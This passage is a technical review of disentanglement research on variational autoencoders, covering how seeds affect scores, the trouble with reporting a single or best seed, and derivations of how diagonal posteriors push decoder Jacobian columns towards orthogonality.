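The percentages depend on which settings the researchers included. A wider range of strengths would probably have raised the strength's share, and a method that fails outright raises the method's share. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on the *Scream* images, which may partly explain why the method's share is so large there. The percentages also don't measure how large the differences in score are. On Cars3D, method and strength together explain 4% of the variance in the BetaVAE score. If nearly all the models had almost the same score,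 the 96% due to the seed would correspond to only small differences.

The regression also does not separate the effects of the things a seed controls. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise added to the codes, and a difference in any of these could lead two runs to different results. Nor does the regression identify which seeds give good results. Seed 7 could be good for FactorVAE and bad for β-TCVAE, and both deviations would count towards the remainder.

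Part of the remaining variation could have been measurement error, because every score uses a random sample of images. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the 2020 journal version of the study, the researchers computed the scores twice. The rankings were fairly stable with 10,000 images but much less stable with 100. So most of the variation between seeds probably comes from real differences between the trained models.

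The journal version also added MPI3D, a data set of photographs of a robotic arm, and a seventh score, the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how little a latent changes when factors other than its own change. The total rose to more than 14,000 models. The text still gives 37% and 59%, but the percentages in the enlarged table average 43% and 64%. Almost all of the increase comes from IRS, for which method and strength explain 90% of the variance. Without IRS, the averages are about 38% and 60%. Since IRS correlates only weakly with most of the other scores, the higher averages are not evidence that the seed matters less for disentanglement as measured by those scores.

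### Overlapping scores on Cars3D

Locatello and colleagues illustrated the effect of the seed with FactorVAE scores on Cars3D. The scores of the six methods overlap heavily. Even among models trained with the FactorVAE method, a good run at a bad regularization strength often scores higher than a bad run at a good one.

Methods whose ranges overlap can still differ on average. For this score on Cars3D, the method explains 26% of the variance, and method and strength together explain 42%. Suppose one method averages 0.6 and another 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. The method then explains only 10% of the variance. If each method's scores are normally distributed, a random run of the worse method beats a random run of the better one about 32% of the time. Averaging 50 runs per method would easily show which is better, but someone who trains a single model with the better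 method may well get a worse model than the other method would have produced.

No method was consistently the best across data sets and scores. Some reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets, and Locatello and colleagues noted that other regularization strengths might have changed the comparison.

Two disentanglement scores can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders. The journal version compares a FactorVAE model and a DIP-VAE-I model trained on Shapes3D. When the researchers varied one latent at a time, the two models looked similarly disentangled, with perhaps a slight advantage for the DIP-VAE-I model. Its MIG was lower (0.33 against 0.66), but its DCI disentanglement was higher (0.94 against 0.77). The rankings can differ because MIG and DCI disentanglement penalise different faults.

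### Choosing a run without labels

When runs differ this much, one remedy is to train many models and keep a good one, but computing any of the disentanglement scores requires the true factors. Anyone who has those could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels for the data set it was trained on.

They found no general rule for choosing settings. By median score over 50 seeds, no method was best everywhere, and none had a regularization strength that worked consistently. Even with a reliable rule, the user would still have to tell good seeds from bad ones.

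"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" also tested whether quantities that need no labels could identify the more disentangled runs. It ranked the models by reconstruction error, divergence from the prior, ELBO and total correlation, and compared each ranking with the ranking by each disentanglement score. Some correlations appeared, but with no clear pattern across data sets. This is unsurprising for reconstruction error and total correlation, since rotating the latents can change how disentangled they are without changing either quantity.

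The ELBO result is harder to interpret because the ELBO can change under rotation. Locatello and colleagues report correlations for each data set as a whole, not for the 50 runs of a single setting. Training with a higher β generally lowers the ordinary ELBO whether or not the latents match the factors, which could hide a relation among runs with the same β.

They also tried choosing the settings on a data set with known factors and using them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random, and found the method and strength with the highest score for that seed. They then compared a model with the same method and strength but another seed to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the selected settings did at least as well as the random one.

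| Where the comparison took place | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Both different | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Comparing two randomly chosen models would give a success rate a little over 50%, because ties count as successes. Settings chosen on one data set with one score were therefore of almost no use on another data set with another score. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which contain the same shapes. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the data set in question, and even then the selected settings did worse than a random model in about one trial in five. Selection with a single seed can pick a setting that scored well by chance, and a good setting can still produce a bad run.

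A high disentanglement score also brought less practical benefit than many had hoped. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. This ratio measures how efficiently the classifiers learn from few examples, and it did not reliably rise with the disentanglement scores. The journal version cites later work that found benefits in abstract visual reasoning and fairness, where the task depends more directly on how the code separates the factors.

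### Three seeds, one seed and the best seed

Few later researchers had the compute for 50 runs per setting. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of VAE on five data sets with three seeds each. They found that a method could vary a lot across seeds on one data set and be stable on another. On dSprites, the DCI disentanglement of their β-VAE with β = 4 ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, and that of DIP-VAE-II from 0.096 to 0.314, while the ordinary VAE was consistently poor, at 0.100 ± 0.019. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE varied less than the ordinary VAE, scoring 0.805 ± 0.011 compared with 0.669 ± 0.088.

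Three runs can reveal a large spread but are too few to measure it well. Roy and colleagues call the β-VAE's advantage over the ordinary VAE on dSprites statistically significant because the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. But the interval they give for the β-VAE, 0.176 to 0.434, is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. A standard 95% interval for three runs with this much scatter would extend from below 0 to about 0.70. The β-VAE may well be better on average, but these runs do not establish it.

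They also varied β on dSprites using only seed 0:

| β | DCI disentanglement, seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.573 |

Roy and colleagues attribute the dip at β = 8 to competition between keeping latents and suppressing them. However, the value at β = 4 is the highest of their three runs at that setting. If we replace it with the three-run average of 0.305, the dip disappears and the scores rise steadily with β. Each of the other values comes from a single run, so the steady rise is also uncertain.

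Some researchers train a model with many seeds but report only one. In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, Shi (2026) tested a constraint that raises the entropy of each latent. Shi trained every model with ten seeds but, for each family of models, reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. This was seed 1 for the ordinary VAE and its variants, and seed 10 for the β-VAEs. The β-VAE's FactorVAE score on dSprites was 0.891 with the constraint and 0.847 without it.

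That comparison is between only two runs. Shi calls the procedure best-case and lists it as a limitation, but the abstract gives the two scores without mentioning it. Locatello and colleagues found reconstruction error to be an unreliable guide to disentanglement, so seed 10 may not be the best case for this score. The difference of 0.044 could come from the constraint or the seed, and results from the other nine seeds would have helped to tell which.

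Choosing the seed by its disentanglement score would be worse, because the reported result would then improve with the number of runs even if the model stayed the same. Rolínek and colleagues' restarts of a β-VAE on dSprites scored 0.33 ± 0.15. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 0.56 and the best of 50 about 0.67.

Reporting the best run also favours erratic methods. A method that scores 0.45 ± 0.15 is worse on average than one that scores 0.50 ± 0.05, but the best of ten runs would average 0.68 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Locatello and colleagues also objected that best-run reporting shows a good model exists but gives a user without labels no way to find it.

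### What all the models had in common

The study covered a narrow range of models and data. Locatello and colleagues did not vary the architecture, activation functions, reconstruction loss, optimiser, batch size or number of latents. They tested only images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were all equally common. They trained every method on batches of 64, although β-TCVAE originally used 2,048 and the two DIP-VAEs used 400. Chen and colleagues had found that small batches made little difference to β-TCVAE.

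An analysis of variance can only measure the effects of factors that differ between models. If a convolutional decoder helps all six methods equally, it raises every score but explains none of the variance. The finding that the method accounts for 37% of the variance therefore reflects differences between six ways of modifying the ELBO, and does not measure how much disentanglement comes from what they share.

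All 12,600 models, including the ordinary VAEs, used a diagonal posterior. Because none had a full posterior, the study could not test whether the diagonal form helps to line up the latents with the factors.

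## How a diagonal posterior makes the decoder's columns orthogonal (2019)

In 2019 two groups showed how the diagonal posterior can select one set of latent axes from the infinitely many that fit the data equally well. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proved this for linear decoders. Rolínek and colleagues gave an approximate argument for nonlinear decoders. They also trained the same β-VAE with a diagonal and with a full posterior, the comparison missing from the 12,600 models. The linear case comes first because its exact posterior has a simple formula.

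### Linear decoders and principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most. In 1999 Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop turned it into a probability model, probabilistic PCA, which is the generative half of a VAE with a linear decoder d(z) = Jz + b. The Jacobian of this decoder is the same matrix J at every code. For n latents and noise variance σ², the likelihood is highest when

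J = U (Λ − σ²I)^{1/2} R

The columns of U are the n leading principal directions of the data, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the data's variances λ₁, …, λₙ along them. The matrix R can be any rotation of latent space, because rotation leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged. Maximum likelihood therefore determines the subspace that the principal directions span but doesn't assign a direction to each latent.

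The exact posterior in this model is Gaussian, with the same covariance for every image:

σ² (JᵀJ + σ²I)⁻¹ = σ² Rᵀ Λ⁻¹ R

Substituting JᵀJ = Rᵀ(Λ − σ²I)R gives the right-hand side, since adding σ²I leaves RᵀΛR. If the variances λⱼ all differ, the exact posterior's covariance is diagonal only when R just permutes the axes and flips signs, by the same eigenvector argument that tied orthogonal columns to axis alignment. With any other R, the latents are correlated in the exact posterior, so a diagonal posterior cannot match it.

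The mismatch lowers the ELBO below the log-likelihood, and Lucas and colleagues computed the shortfall for the best diagonal encoder. Writing cⱼ for column j of J, it is

gap = ½ · [ Σⱼ log( ‖cⱼ‖² + σ² ) − log det( JᵀJ + σ²I ) ]

Take the three-pixel decoder from the first section, whose columns have lengths 6 and 3, and let σ² = 1. The exact posterior has variances 1/37 and 1/10 and no covariance, so the gap is zero. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents,

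```
J′ᵀJ′ + I = |  23.5  −13.5 |     posterior covariance = | 0.064  0.036 |
            | −13.5   23.5 |                            | 0.036  0.064 |
```

Raising both latents together now changes the image relatively little, so the image determines their sum less precisely than their difference, and the latents are positively correlated in the posterior. The best diagonal Gaussian has variance 1/23.5 ≈ 0.043 for each latent and gives an ELBO that is ½·ln(23.5²/370) ≈ 0.20 nats per image below the log-likelihood. The images are equally probable under both decoders, but the rotated decoder has the lower ELBO.

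Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already found this penalty in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder*. For a linear decoder, they solved for the best encoder with a full posterior covariance and with a diagonal one, then compared the resulting objectives. The diagonal version is never better, and the two are equal if and only if JᵀJ is diagonal.

Lucas and colleagues proved that at the ELBO's global maximum, the decoder's columns are the principal directions, each scaled by its own factor. They also showed that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. Whenever the columns are not orthogonal, some small rotation of the latents raises the ELBO by bringing the diagonal posterior closer to the exact one without changing the likelihood. When they trained linear VAEs on 1,000 MNIST digits, the final ELBO was almost indistinguishable from the maximum log-likelihood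 of probabilistic PCA.

The incentive exists only when the variances differ, and its strength depends on how much they differ. For two latents turned 45 degrees out of place, the gap is ½·ln[ ((λ₁ + λ₂)/2)² / (λ₁λ₂) ]. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiment with a flat square, the gap is zero when the sides are equal, 0.017 nats when one side is 1.2 times as long, and 0.080 nats at 1.5 times. These gaps are small, but as they grew, the average misalignment fell from 0.49 to 0.20 to 0.01, on a scale described below where 0 means axis-aligned.

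Allen later trained linear VAEs on Gaussian data, with either a diagonal or a full posterior. Both models fitted the data, but the decoder's right singular vectors turned towards the latent axes only with the diagonal posterior. That model also learned noticeably more slowly. Allen attributes this to the time the vectors take to turn, since the diagonal model has to reach one of a finite number of solutions, whereas the full model can use any rotation.

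### Precise latents and unused latents

The same formulas explain why a VAE often leaves some of its latents unused. At the optimum, the column for principal direction j has squared length λⱼ − σ². A direction in which the data vary by less than the assumed noise gets no column at all. The best diagonal posterior for latent j has variance

τⱼ² = σ² / ( ‖cⱼ‖² + σ² )

so a long column goes with a small variance, and a column of length zero goes with a variance of exactly 1, as in the prior.

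Orthogonality also limits how many latents the decoder can use. Nonzero orthogonal columns are linearly independent, so if the reconstructions vary in only r directions, at most r columns can be nonzero. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a full posterior, which lets an equally good decoder spread the r directions over r or more latents. They also found that the diagonal form breaks a continuous family of solutions into separate optima. With ten latents and five directions, there are at least 30,240 of these optima, which differ in which latent represents which direction. All of them are equally good in the linear model, but Dai and colleagues suspected that a similar separation in nonlinear models might trap training in a worse solution.

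Unused latents are common in nonlinear VAEs too. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and counted a latent as collapsed if its divergence from the prior stayed below 0.01 nats on at least 99% of the images. With σ² fixed at 10, 1 and 0.1, the shares of collapsed latents were 90%, 27% and 3%. The linear theory predicts more collapse at higher σ². Raising β amounts to assuming more noise, so it should also make more latents collapse. On photographs of celebrities, the pattern was less regular, with 81%, 3% and 33% collapsed at the same values of σ².

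Rolínek and colleagues built their nonlinear argument on this division. They assume a polarised regime, in which every latent is either active or passive. An active latent has a posterior variance far below 1. A passive one has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, and changing it has no effect on the decoder's output. Passive latents then drop out of the divergence, and for active ones τ² is negligible beside −log τ². With k active latents, the divergence for one image becomes approximately

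½ · Σⱼ ( μⱼ² − log τⱼ² − 1 ),  j = 1, …, k

At τ² = 0.01, for example, leaving out the τ² term changes τ² − log τ² from 4.615 to 4.605. Rolínek and colleagues compared the simplified divergence with the full one during training. On dSprites with five latents, the error stayed below 3% for the last 97.8% of training. With ten latents, it stayed below 3% for the last 90.6%, the smallest share in any of their experiments.

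*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) supports the division with measurements from 180 trained models of four architectures. Two tests for collapse, one based on the variance of a latent's mean and the other on its entropy, agreed on more than 99% of latents because the collapsed ones were far from the rest. But some latents are mixed, meaning they are active for some images and passive for others. Rolínek and colleagues' definition doesn't account for these because it classifies each latent only once for the whole data set. Clapham and colleagues also found that the tiny variations left in a collapsed latent's mean can still predict factors once rescaled. This matters for reading factors from the latent code, but hardly affects the argument here, which concerns how much each latent contributes to the loss.

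### The price of noise

In a nonlinear VAE the exact posterior has no simple formula, so Rolínek and colleagues worked from the loss that training actually minimises. They first split the reconstruction error in two:

E‖x − d(z)‖² = ‖x − d(μ)‖² + E‖d(μ) − d(z)‖²

The first term on the right-hand side is the error the autoencoder would make without noise in the code. The second is the extra error due to the noise. The split is exact when the noisy reconstructions average to d(μ), as they do for a linear decoder. Rotating the latents and adjusting both networks to match leaves the noiseless error unchanged, so any preference among rotations must come from the noise.

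Write the noisy code as z = μ + ε. For small noise, d(μ + ε) is close to d(μ) + Jε, where J is the decoder Jacobian at μ, and the noise part becomes

E‖Jε‖² = Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² τⱼ²

A diagonal posterior adds independent noise to each latent, so the cross terms between the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J disappear even if the columns aren't orthogonal. The reconstruction error from this noise depends on J only through the lengths of its columns, and rotating the latents changes these lengths.

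The encoder could make the cost as small as it liked by shrinking every τⱼ, but the divergence charges for precision. Rolínek and colleagues hold that charge fixed:

Σⱼ −log τⱼ² = C

They suggest reading C as the total number of significant digits to share among the latents. Rotation preserves Σⱼ μⱼ², so the rest of the divergence does not change.

How to divide the budget follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which for k positive numbers puts their sum at no less than k times the k-th root of their product, with equality when they are all the same. Applied to the terms ‖cⱼ‖²τⱼ², it gives

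Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² τⱼ² ≥ k · ( Πⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² )^{1/k} · e^{−C/k}

The best encoder thus makes every active latent contribute the same amount of error to the image, and a latent with a longer column gets a proportionally smaller variance. Burgess and colleagues had described this arrangement in words.

Once the budget is divided this way, only the product of the column lengths remains to be reduced. Hadamard's inequality gives its minimum. For a matrix with non-zero singular values s₁, …, sₖ,

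Πⱼ ‖cⱼ‖ ≥ Πⱼ sⱼ

with equality exactly when the columns are orthogonal. In two dimensions the inequality is a fact about parallelograms. Two columns at an angle φ span an area ‖c₁‖·‖c₂‖·sin φ, which equals s₁s₂. Rotating the latents changes the lengths and the angle but not the area, so the product of the lengths is smallest when sin φ = 1, at a right angle. With more columns, volume takes the place of area.

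Rotating the latents to minimise the loss from noise therefore makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian orthogonal. If the singular values differ, it also makes the Jacobian axis-aligned.

### A worked example

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder whose columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, so the noise cost is 50τ₁² + 3τ₂². The budget fixes the product τ₁τ₂, which serves as the unit of cost below. (Rolínek and colleagues write this unit as e^{−C}, but by their own constraint it is e^{−C/2}. The comparison is the same either way.)

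If both latents have the same variance, the penalty is 53 units. The best division sets 50τ₁² equal to 3τ₂². The less influential latent then has about 17 times the variance of the other, and the penalty falls to 2·√(50·3) ≈ 24.5 units.

Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees changes the squared column lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the best cost to 52.4 units. The squared lengths still add up to 53, as they do for every rotation, so an encoder with equal variances would have a cost of 53 units whichever axes the model used. Good axes help only because the encoder can give the latents different precisions. At 45 degrees both latents affect the image about equally, so the encoder can't add much noise to either.

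Rolínek and colleagues compare these two decoders, but the one with the lower loss is not the optimum. Its columns have a dot product of 4 − 3 − 5 = −4, and the angle between them is about 109 degrees. Rotating the latent axes by about 5 degrees makes the columns orthogonal and reduces the loss slightly further.

| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Angle between columns | Lowest noise cost |
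|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 50 and 3 | 109° | 24.5 |
| Turned by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 26° | 52.4 |
| Turned by about 5° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 90° | 23.2 |

A full posterior would reach 23.2 units with all three decoders, because it can correlate the noise in the two latents to suit any rotation. The preference for orthogonal columns should therefore vanish in an experiment that allows covariances in the posterior and changes nothing else.

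### Diagonal and full posteriors compared

To test it, Rolínek and colleagues defined the distance to orthogonality, which measures how far a decoder is from axis alignment. For each image, they compute the right singular vectors V of the decoder's Jacobian and find the nearest matrix P that only permutes axes and flips signs. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of V and P, averaged over images. A value of 0 means that the Jacobian is axis-aligned at every image measured. The scale depends on the number of latents, so they also report the distance for decoders with random weights.

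The dSprites experiments used five latents, fully connected networks and β = 4. The column of angles below is a conversion that shows how far each right singular vector would be from its axis if all five were equally far off.

| Model on dSprites | Distance to orthogonality | Equivalent angle | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 20° | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
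| Ordinary VAE, diagonal posterior | 1.08 ± 0.15 | 28° | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| Plain autoencoder, no noise | 1.62 ± 0.03 | 42° | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| β-VAE, full posterior | 1.73 ± 0.14 | 46° | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 ± 0.11 | 49° | – |

The two β-VAEs differ only in whether the posterior can have covariances. Allowing them more than doubled the distance and cut the disentanglement score by almost two thirds. The full-posterior model still had noise in its code and a penalty for diverging from the prior, so neither is enough to align the axes. The plain autoencoder was about as badly aligned as the full-posterior model.

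The same ordering held on the other data sets. For points on a flat rectangle embedded linearly in three dimensions, the distance was 0.00 with the diagonal posterior and 0.34 with the full one. With a nonlinear embedding in six dimensions, the distances were 0.18 and 0.55. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where the distance was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with the full posterior and 2.11 for a random decoder. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the corresponding distances were 1.36, 2.02 and 2.11.

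Even the best dSprites models were some way from perfect alignment, though part of the remaining distance may come from the measure. The distance can be large even for two orthogonal columns if they are equally long, as the columns for horizontal and vertical position can be. The distance measures axis alignment, so it can overstate how far the columns are from orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues chose β by the disentanglement score. Very small values made the orthogonalising effect negligible, and very large ones left fewer active latents than factors. Choosing β this way could favour the diagonal β-VAE, since a full-posterior model might do best at another value. In Allen's later comparison on dSprites, with ten latents and five runs per setting, disentanglement broadly rose with β under the diagonal posterior and had no clear trend under the full one. So the choice of β probably does not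 explain the difference between the two models. Simon and colleagues also found lower average disentanglement over ten seeds when they removed the bias towards orthogonality from VAEs.

The distance also varies between runs of the same model. Rolínek and colleagues plotted it against the disentanglement score for many restarts of the dSprites β-VAE, and runs with better-aligned Jacobians tended to score higher. This was the first sign of what distinguishes a good seed from a bad one, and computing the distance requires no labels. However, the researchers call the correlation clear without giving a coefficient, and their plot combines runs of 10, 30 and 50 passes through the data. If longer training improves both quantities, some of the correlation reflects training time rather than the seed. The correlation also doesn't explain why some runs end with poorly aligned axes when the loss favors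 alignment in all of them.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof for nonlinear decoders relies on several simplifications, some more harmful than others.

The main theorem minimises the sum over images of the logarithm of the reconstruction loss caused by latent noise. A VAE minimises the sum without the logarithm, but the conclusion still holds. The theorem uses the logarithm because all images share one precision budget, and with the logarithm the minimum doesn't depend on how that budget is divided. Rolínek and colleagues concede that this makes the argument indirect, but they also prove that for a single image with its own budget, the loss itself is lowest when the decoder's columns are orthogonal. When the sum of these losses is at a minimum, each image's loss must be as low as its share of the budget allows, so its columns must be orthogonal too.

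Linearising the decoder is a more serious step. It is accurate when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the decoder curves, but the least important active latents have the most noise, and raising β increases the noise in general. In the dSprites experiment, the Jacobians were better aligned at β = 4 than at β = 1, even though the approximation should be worse at β = 4. Kumar and Poole later derived a more general relation between the posterior's covariance and the decoder's derivatives.

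The theorem also treats the rotation at each image as a free variable. A real decoder is one smooth function, so its Jacobians at neighbouring codes must be consistent with each other. Orthogonality imposes one condition for every pair of latents. Five active latents therefore give ten conditions, but a change of coordinates provides only five functions to satisfy them. With four or more active latents, there may be no smooth decoder that generates the same images and has orthogonal columns everywhere, in which case training has to compromise. For the same reason, the theorem's guarantee that every local minimum is global applies only to these free rotations and variances, not to the network's weights.

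Finally, the optimisation changes only the rotation V and the noise. It holds the singular values fixed, which leaves out some competing decoders. Suppose the data lie in a plane, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 along their principal directions. One decoder has columns of lengths 3 and 1 along those directions. Another has orthogonal columns turned 30 degrees from them, with lengths √7 and √3. Both reconstruct the data perfectly from latent means with variance 1, although the turned decoder's means have a correlation of about −0.76. Hadamard's inequality doesn't distinguish the two decoders, since both have orthogonal columns. Their singular values differ, so Rolínek and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the choice between them.

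Zietlow and colleagues, the same three researchers, addressed this gap in 2021. They call their earlier argument "technically incomplete" as a proof that linear VAEs perform PCA, because it shows that the learned directions are orthogonal but not which orthogonal directions they are. This time they held the reconstructions fixed instead of the singular values, required only that each active latent's mean have variance 1, and again minimised the loss due to noise. The minimum now lies at the principal directions. In the example above, the loss is 2·3·1 = 6 units for the principal directions and 2·√21 ≈ 9.2 for the turned ones. The result confirms what Lucas and colleagues had proved from the exact posterior, but it too is limited to linear models. For a nonlinear decoder, Zietlow and colleagues offer it as an intuition about the directions in which the data vary locally.

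None of these proofs refers to the factors. Suppose the two latents in the worked example, with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), were the true factors of some data set. Their effects on the image are not orthogonal, so a model that minimises the loss from noise would turn its axes about 5 degrees away from them, and each latent would mix the two factors slightly. How closely the favoured directions match the factors depends on the data set.

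## The orthogonality penalty in the training objective (2020–2024)

With a linear decoder, the penalty for non-orthogonal columns has an exact formula. It equals the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO under the best diagonal encoder. Rolínek and colleagues argued that nonlinear decoders face a similar penalty, but they held parts of the objective fixed and did not write the penalty as a separate term. Kumar and Poole derived most of that term, and one further step completes it.

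### The best covariance for a nonlinear decoder

Kumar and Poole treat log p(x|z) as a function of the code z for a fixed image x, and expand it to second order around the posterior mean μ:

log p(x|z) ≈ log p(x|μ) + gᵀ(z − μ) + ½ (z − μ)ᵀ H (z − μ)

Here g is the gradient at μ and H is the matrix of second derivatives. When we average over codes drawn from the posterior, the linear term vanishes because the codes average to μ. The quadratic term becomes ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the posterior covariance and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The approximation is good if the posterior is narrow or the higher derivatives are small.

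For a Gaussian decoder, H is −JᵀJ/σ² plus a curvature term, which multiplies each pixel's second derivatives by that pixel's reconstruction error. Kumar and Poole neglect the curvature term, which is small when the reconstructions are accurate or the decoder is nearly linear. In a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, the second derivatives are zero except where the linear pieces meet.

The part of the objective that depends on the covariance is then

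−(β/2) · [ tr(MΣ) − log det Σ ],  with M = I + JᵀJ/(βσ²)

The identity matrix I comes from the prior. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives Σ⁻¹ = M. With a linear decoder and β = 1, Σ is the exact posterior covariance of probabilistic PCA.

Each diagonal entry of M is 1 + ‖cᵢ‖²/(βσ²), so a latent with a longer column has a smaller variance, as in the linear case. An off-diagonal entry is proportional to the dot product of two columns, so it is nonzero when the effects of two latents overlap and a change in one can partly compensate for a change in the other.

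### What a diagonal posterior loses

Kumar and Poole solve for an unrestricted covariance Σ and then conclude that a diagonal one should drive JᵀJ towards a diagonal matrix. This skips a step, because a diagonal Σ can't satisfy Σ⁻¹ = M unless M is already diagonal. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why training would change the decoder.

To fill the gap, restrict Σ to a diagonal matrix with entries τᵢ². The off-diagonal entries of M then drop out of tr(MΣ), and the best variances are τᵢ² = 1/Mᵢᵢ. The diagonal posterior can match only the diagonal of M. Substituting each solution back into the objective gives

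full posterior:  −(β/2) · ( n + log det M )

diagonal posterior:  −(β/2) · ( n + Σᵢ log Mᵢᵢ )

The objective with a diagonal posterior is therefore lower by

penalty = (β/2) · ( Σᵢ log Mᵢᵢ − log det M )

By Hadamard's inequality, the penalty is zero only if M is diagonal, which means that the columns of the decoder's Jacobian J are orthogonal. A full-covariance posterior doesn't favor orthogonal columns, because log det M depends only on the singular values of J, which don't change when the latents rotate.

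At β = 1 the penalty has the same form as Lucas and colleagues' gap for linear decoders, except that J is evaluated at each image's code. The penalty also covers unused latents without assuming a polarised regime. An unused latent gives J a column of zeros, so Mᵢᵢ = 1 and its logarithm is zero.

The weight β appears both in front of the penalty and inside M, and the two have opposite effects. Take the three-pixel decoder from the first section, with its latents rotated by 45 degrees and σ² = 1. If we keep the decoder fixed and change only β, the penalty is:

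| β | Penalty in nats per image |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

At small β the penalty grows in proportion to β, which agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' observation that very small values of β made the orthogonalising effect negligible. At large β, M approaches the identity and the posterior approaches the prior, so little correlation remains to penalise. The penalty values at large β are less reliable, because the expansion assumes little noise and training would also shorten the columns.

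### Kumar and Poole's checks

If a diagonal posterior covariance shapes the decoder, other covariance structures should shape it differently. Kumar and Poole trained VAEs on MNIST with posteriors that allowed latents to covary only within blocks of two or three. In many cases, JᵀJ developed the same block structure. They also compared the β-VAE objective with their approximations on 5,000 held-out images. The values were close over a wide range of β, but the gaps grew as β increased.

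They then trained an autoencoder on photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the decoder's derivatives instead of noise in the code. To avoid computing a determinant, they replaced log det M with its upper bound Σᵢ log Mᵢᵢ and estimated the sum from one randomly chosen column per training step. They introduced the bound as an approximation, but the derivation above shows that it is the correct expression for a diagonal posterior. Over five runs at each β, the generated images had about the same quality as those of a β-VAE, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. The test therefore supports the formula as a description of the objective but doesn't measure disentanglement.

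Their formula also covers other kinds of pixel noise. M then contains JᵀWJ instead of JᵀJ/σ², where W is a diagonal matrix of pixel weights, and the objective favours columns of J that are orthogonal under those weights. Locatello and colleagues' 12,600 models had Bernoulli decoders, so this version applies to them. Kumar and Poole calculate that W is close to the identity when such a decoder fits well, which would make the columns orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

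That calculation leaves out the curvature of the sigmoid, the function that usually converts a network's output into a probability. For a white pixel with a predicted probability of 0.99, the omitted term is about 98 times as large as the one it includes. Adding the omitted term makes each pixel's weight 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Training therefore pushes Bernoulli decoders towards a similar but weighted form of orthogonality, in which a change to a nearly certain pixel counts for much more than the same change to an uncertain one.

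Kumar and Poole observe that rotating latents of unequal variance changes the ELBO, and this can be shown without a Taylor expansion. If a decoder's exact posteriors are diagonal Gaussians, such a rotation always lowers the best achievable ELBO, however nonlinear the decoder is. They extend this to some cases in which the exact posterior lies outside the family of distributions the encoder can represent. The result compares a decoder only with transformed versions of itself, so it doesn't imply that the decoder's latents are the data's underlying factors.

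### The exact condition, and what its average hides

Allen removes both approximations from the covariance formula. By a result known as the Price or Bonnet theorem, the derivative of a Gaussian average with respect to the covariance is half the average second derivative. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives, for a Gaussian decoder,

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βσ²)) · E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(z))·∇²d(z) ]

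where E averages over codes z from the posterior, and the last term multiplies each pixel's error by its matrix of second derivatives. We recover Kumar and Poole's formula by dropping that term and evaluating J only at the mean. Even in a ReLU network this can lose something, since a wide posterior extends across kinks that are absent at the mean.

At the optimum, the full matrix equation holds if Σ is unrestricted, but with a diagonal encoder it only has to hold for the diagonal entries. If the average on the right-hand side has nonzero off-diagonal entries, a posterior with covariances would achieve a higher ELBO, so the diagonal encoder again incurs a penalty. This penalty no longer has a simple formula, because the average depends on Σ.

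A diagonal average doesn't guarantee orthogonal columns at every code. Consider a decoder with two pixels:

d(z) = ( z₁, z₂ + z₁²/2 )

The Jacobian's columns are (1, z₁) and (0, 1), with dot product z₁, and the curvature term has no off-diagonal entries. For an image whose posterior is centred on z₁ = 0, the dot product averages to zero, even though the columns are orthogonal only where z₁ = 0. At z₁ = 0.5, the angle between them is about 63 degrees. The problem is visible only in images whose posteriors are centred at other values of z₁, because their average dot products are nonzero.

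Allen suggests this is why a higher β helps. It widens the posteriors, so they cover more of latent space and overlap more, and the decoder has to satisfy the conditions of several images in the same region. But a wider posterior also averages over more codes, which makes each image's condition less informative about any single code.

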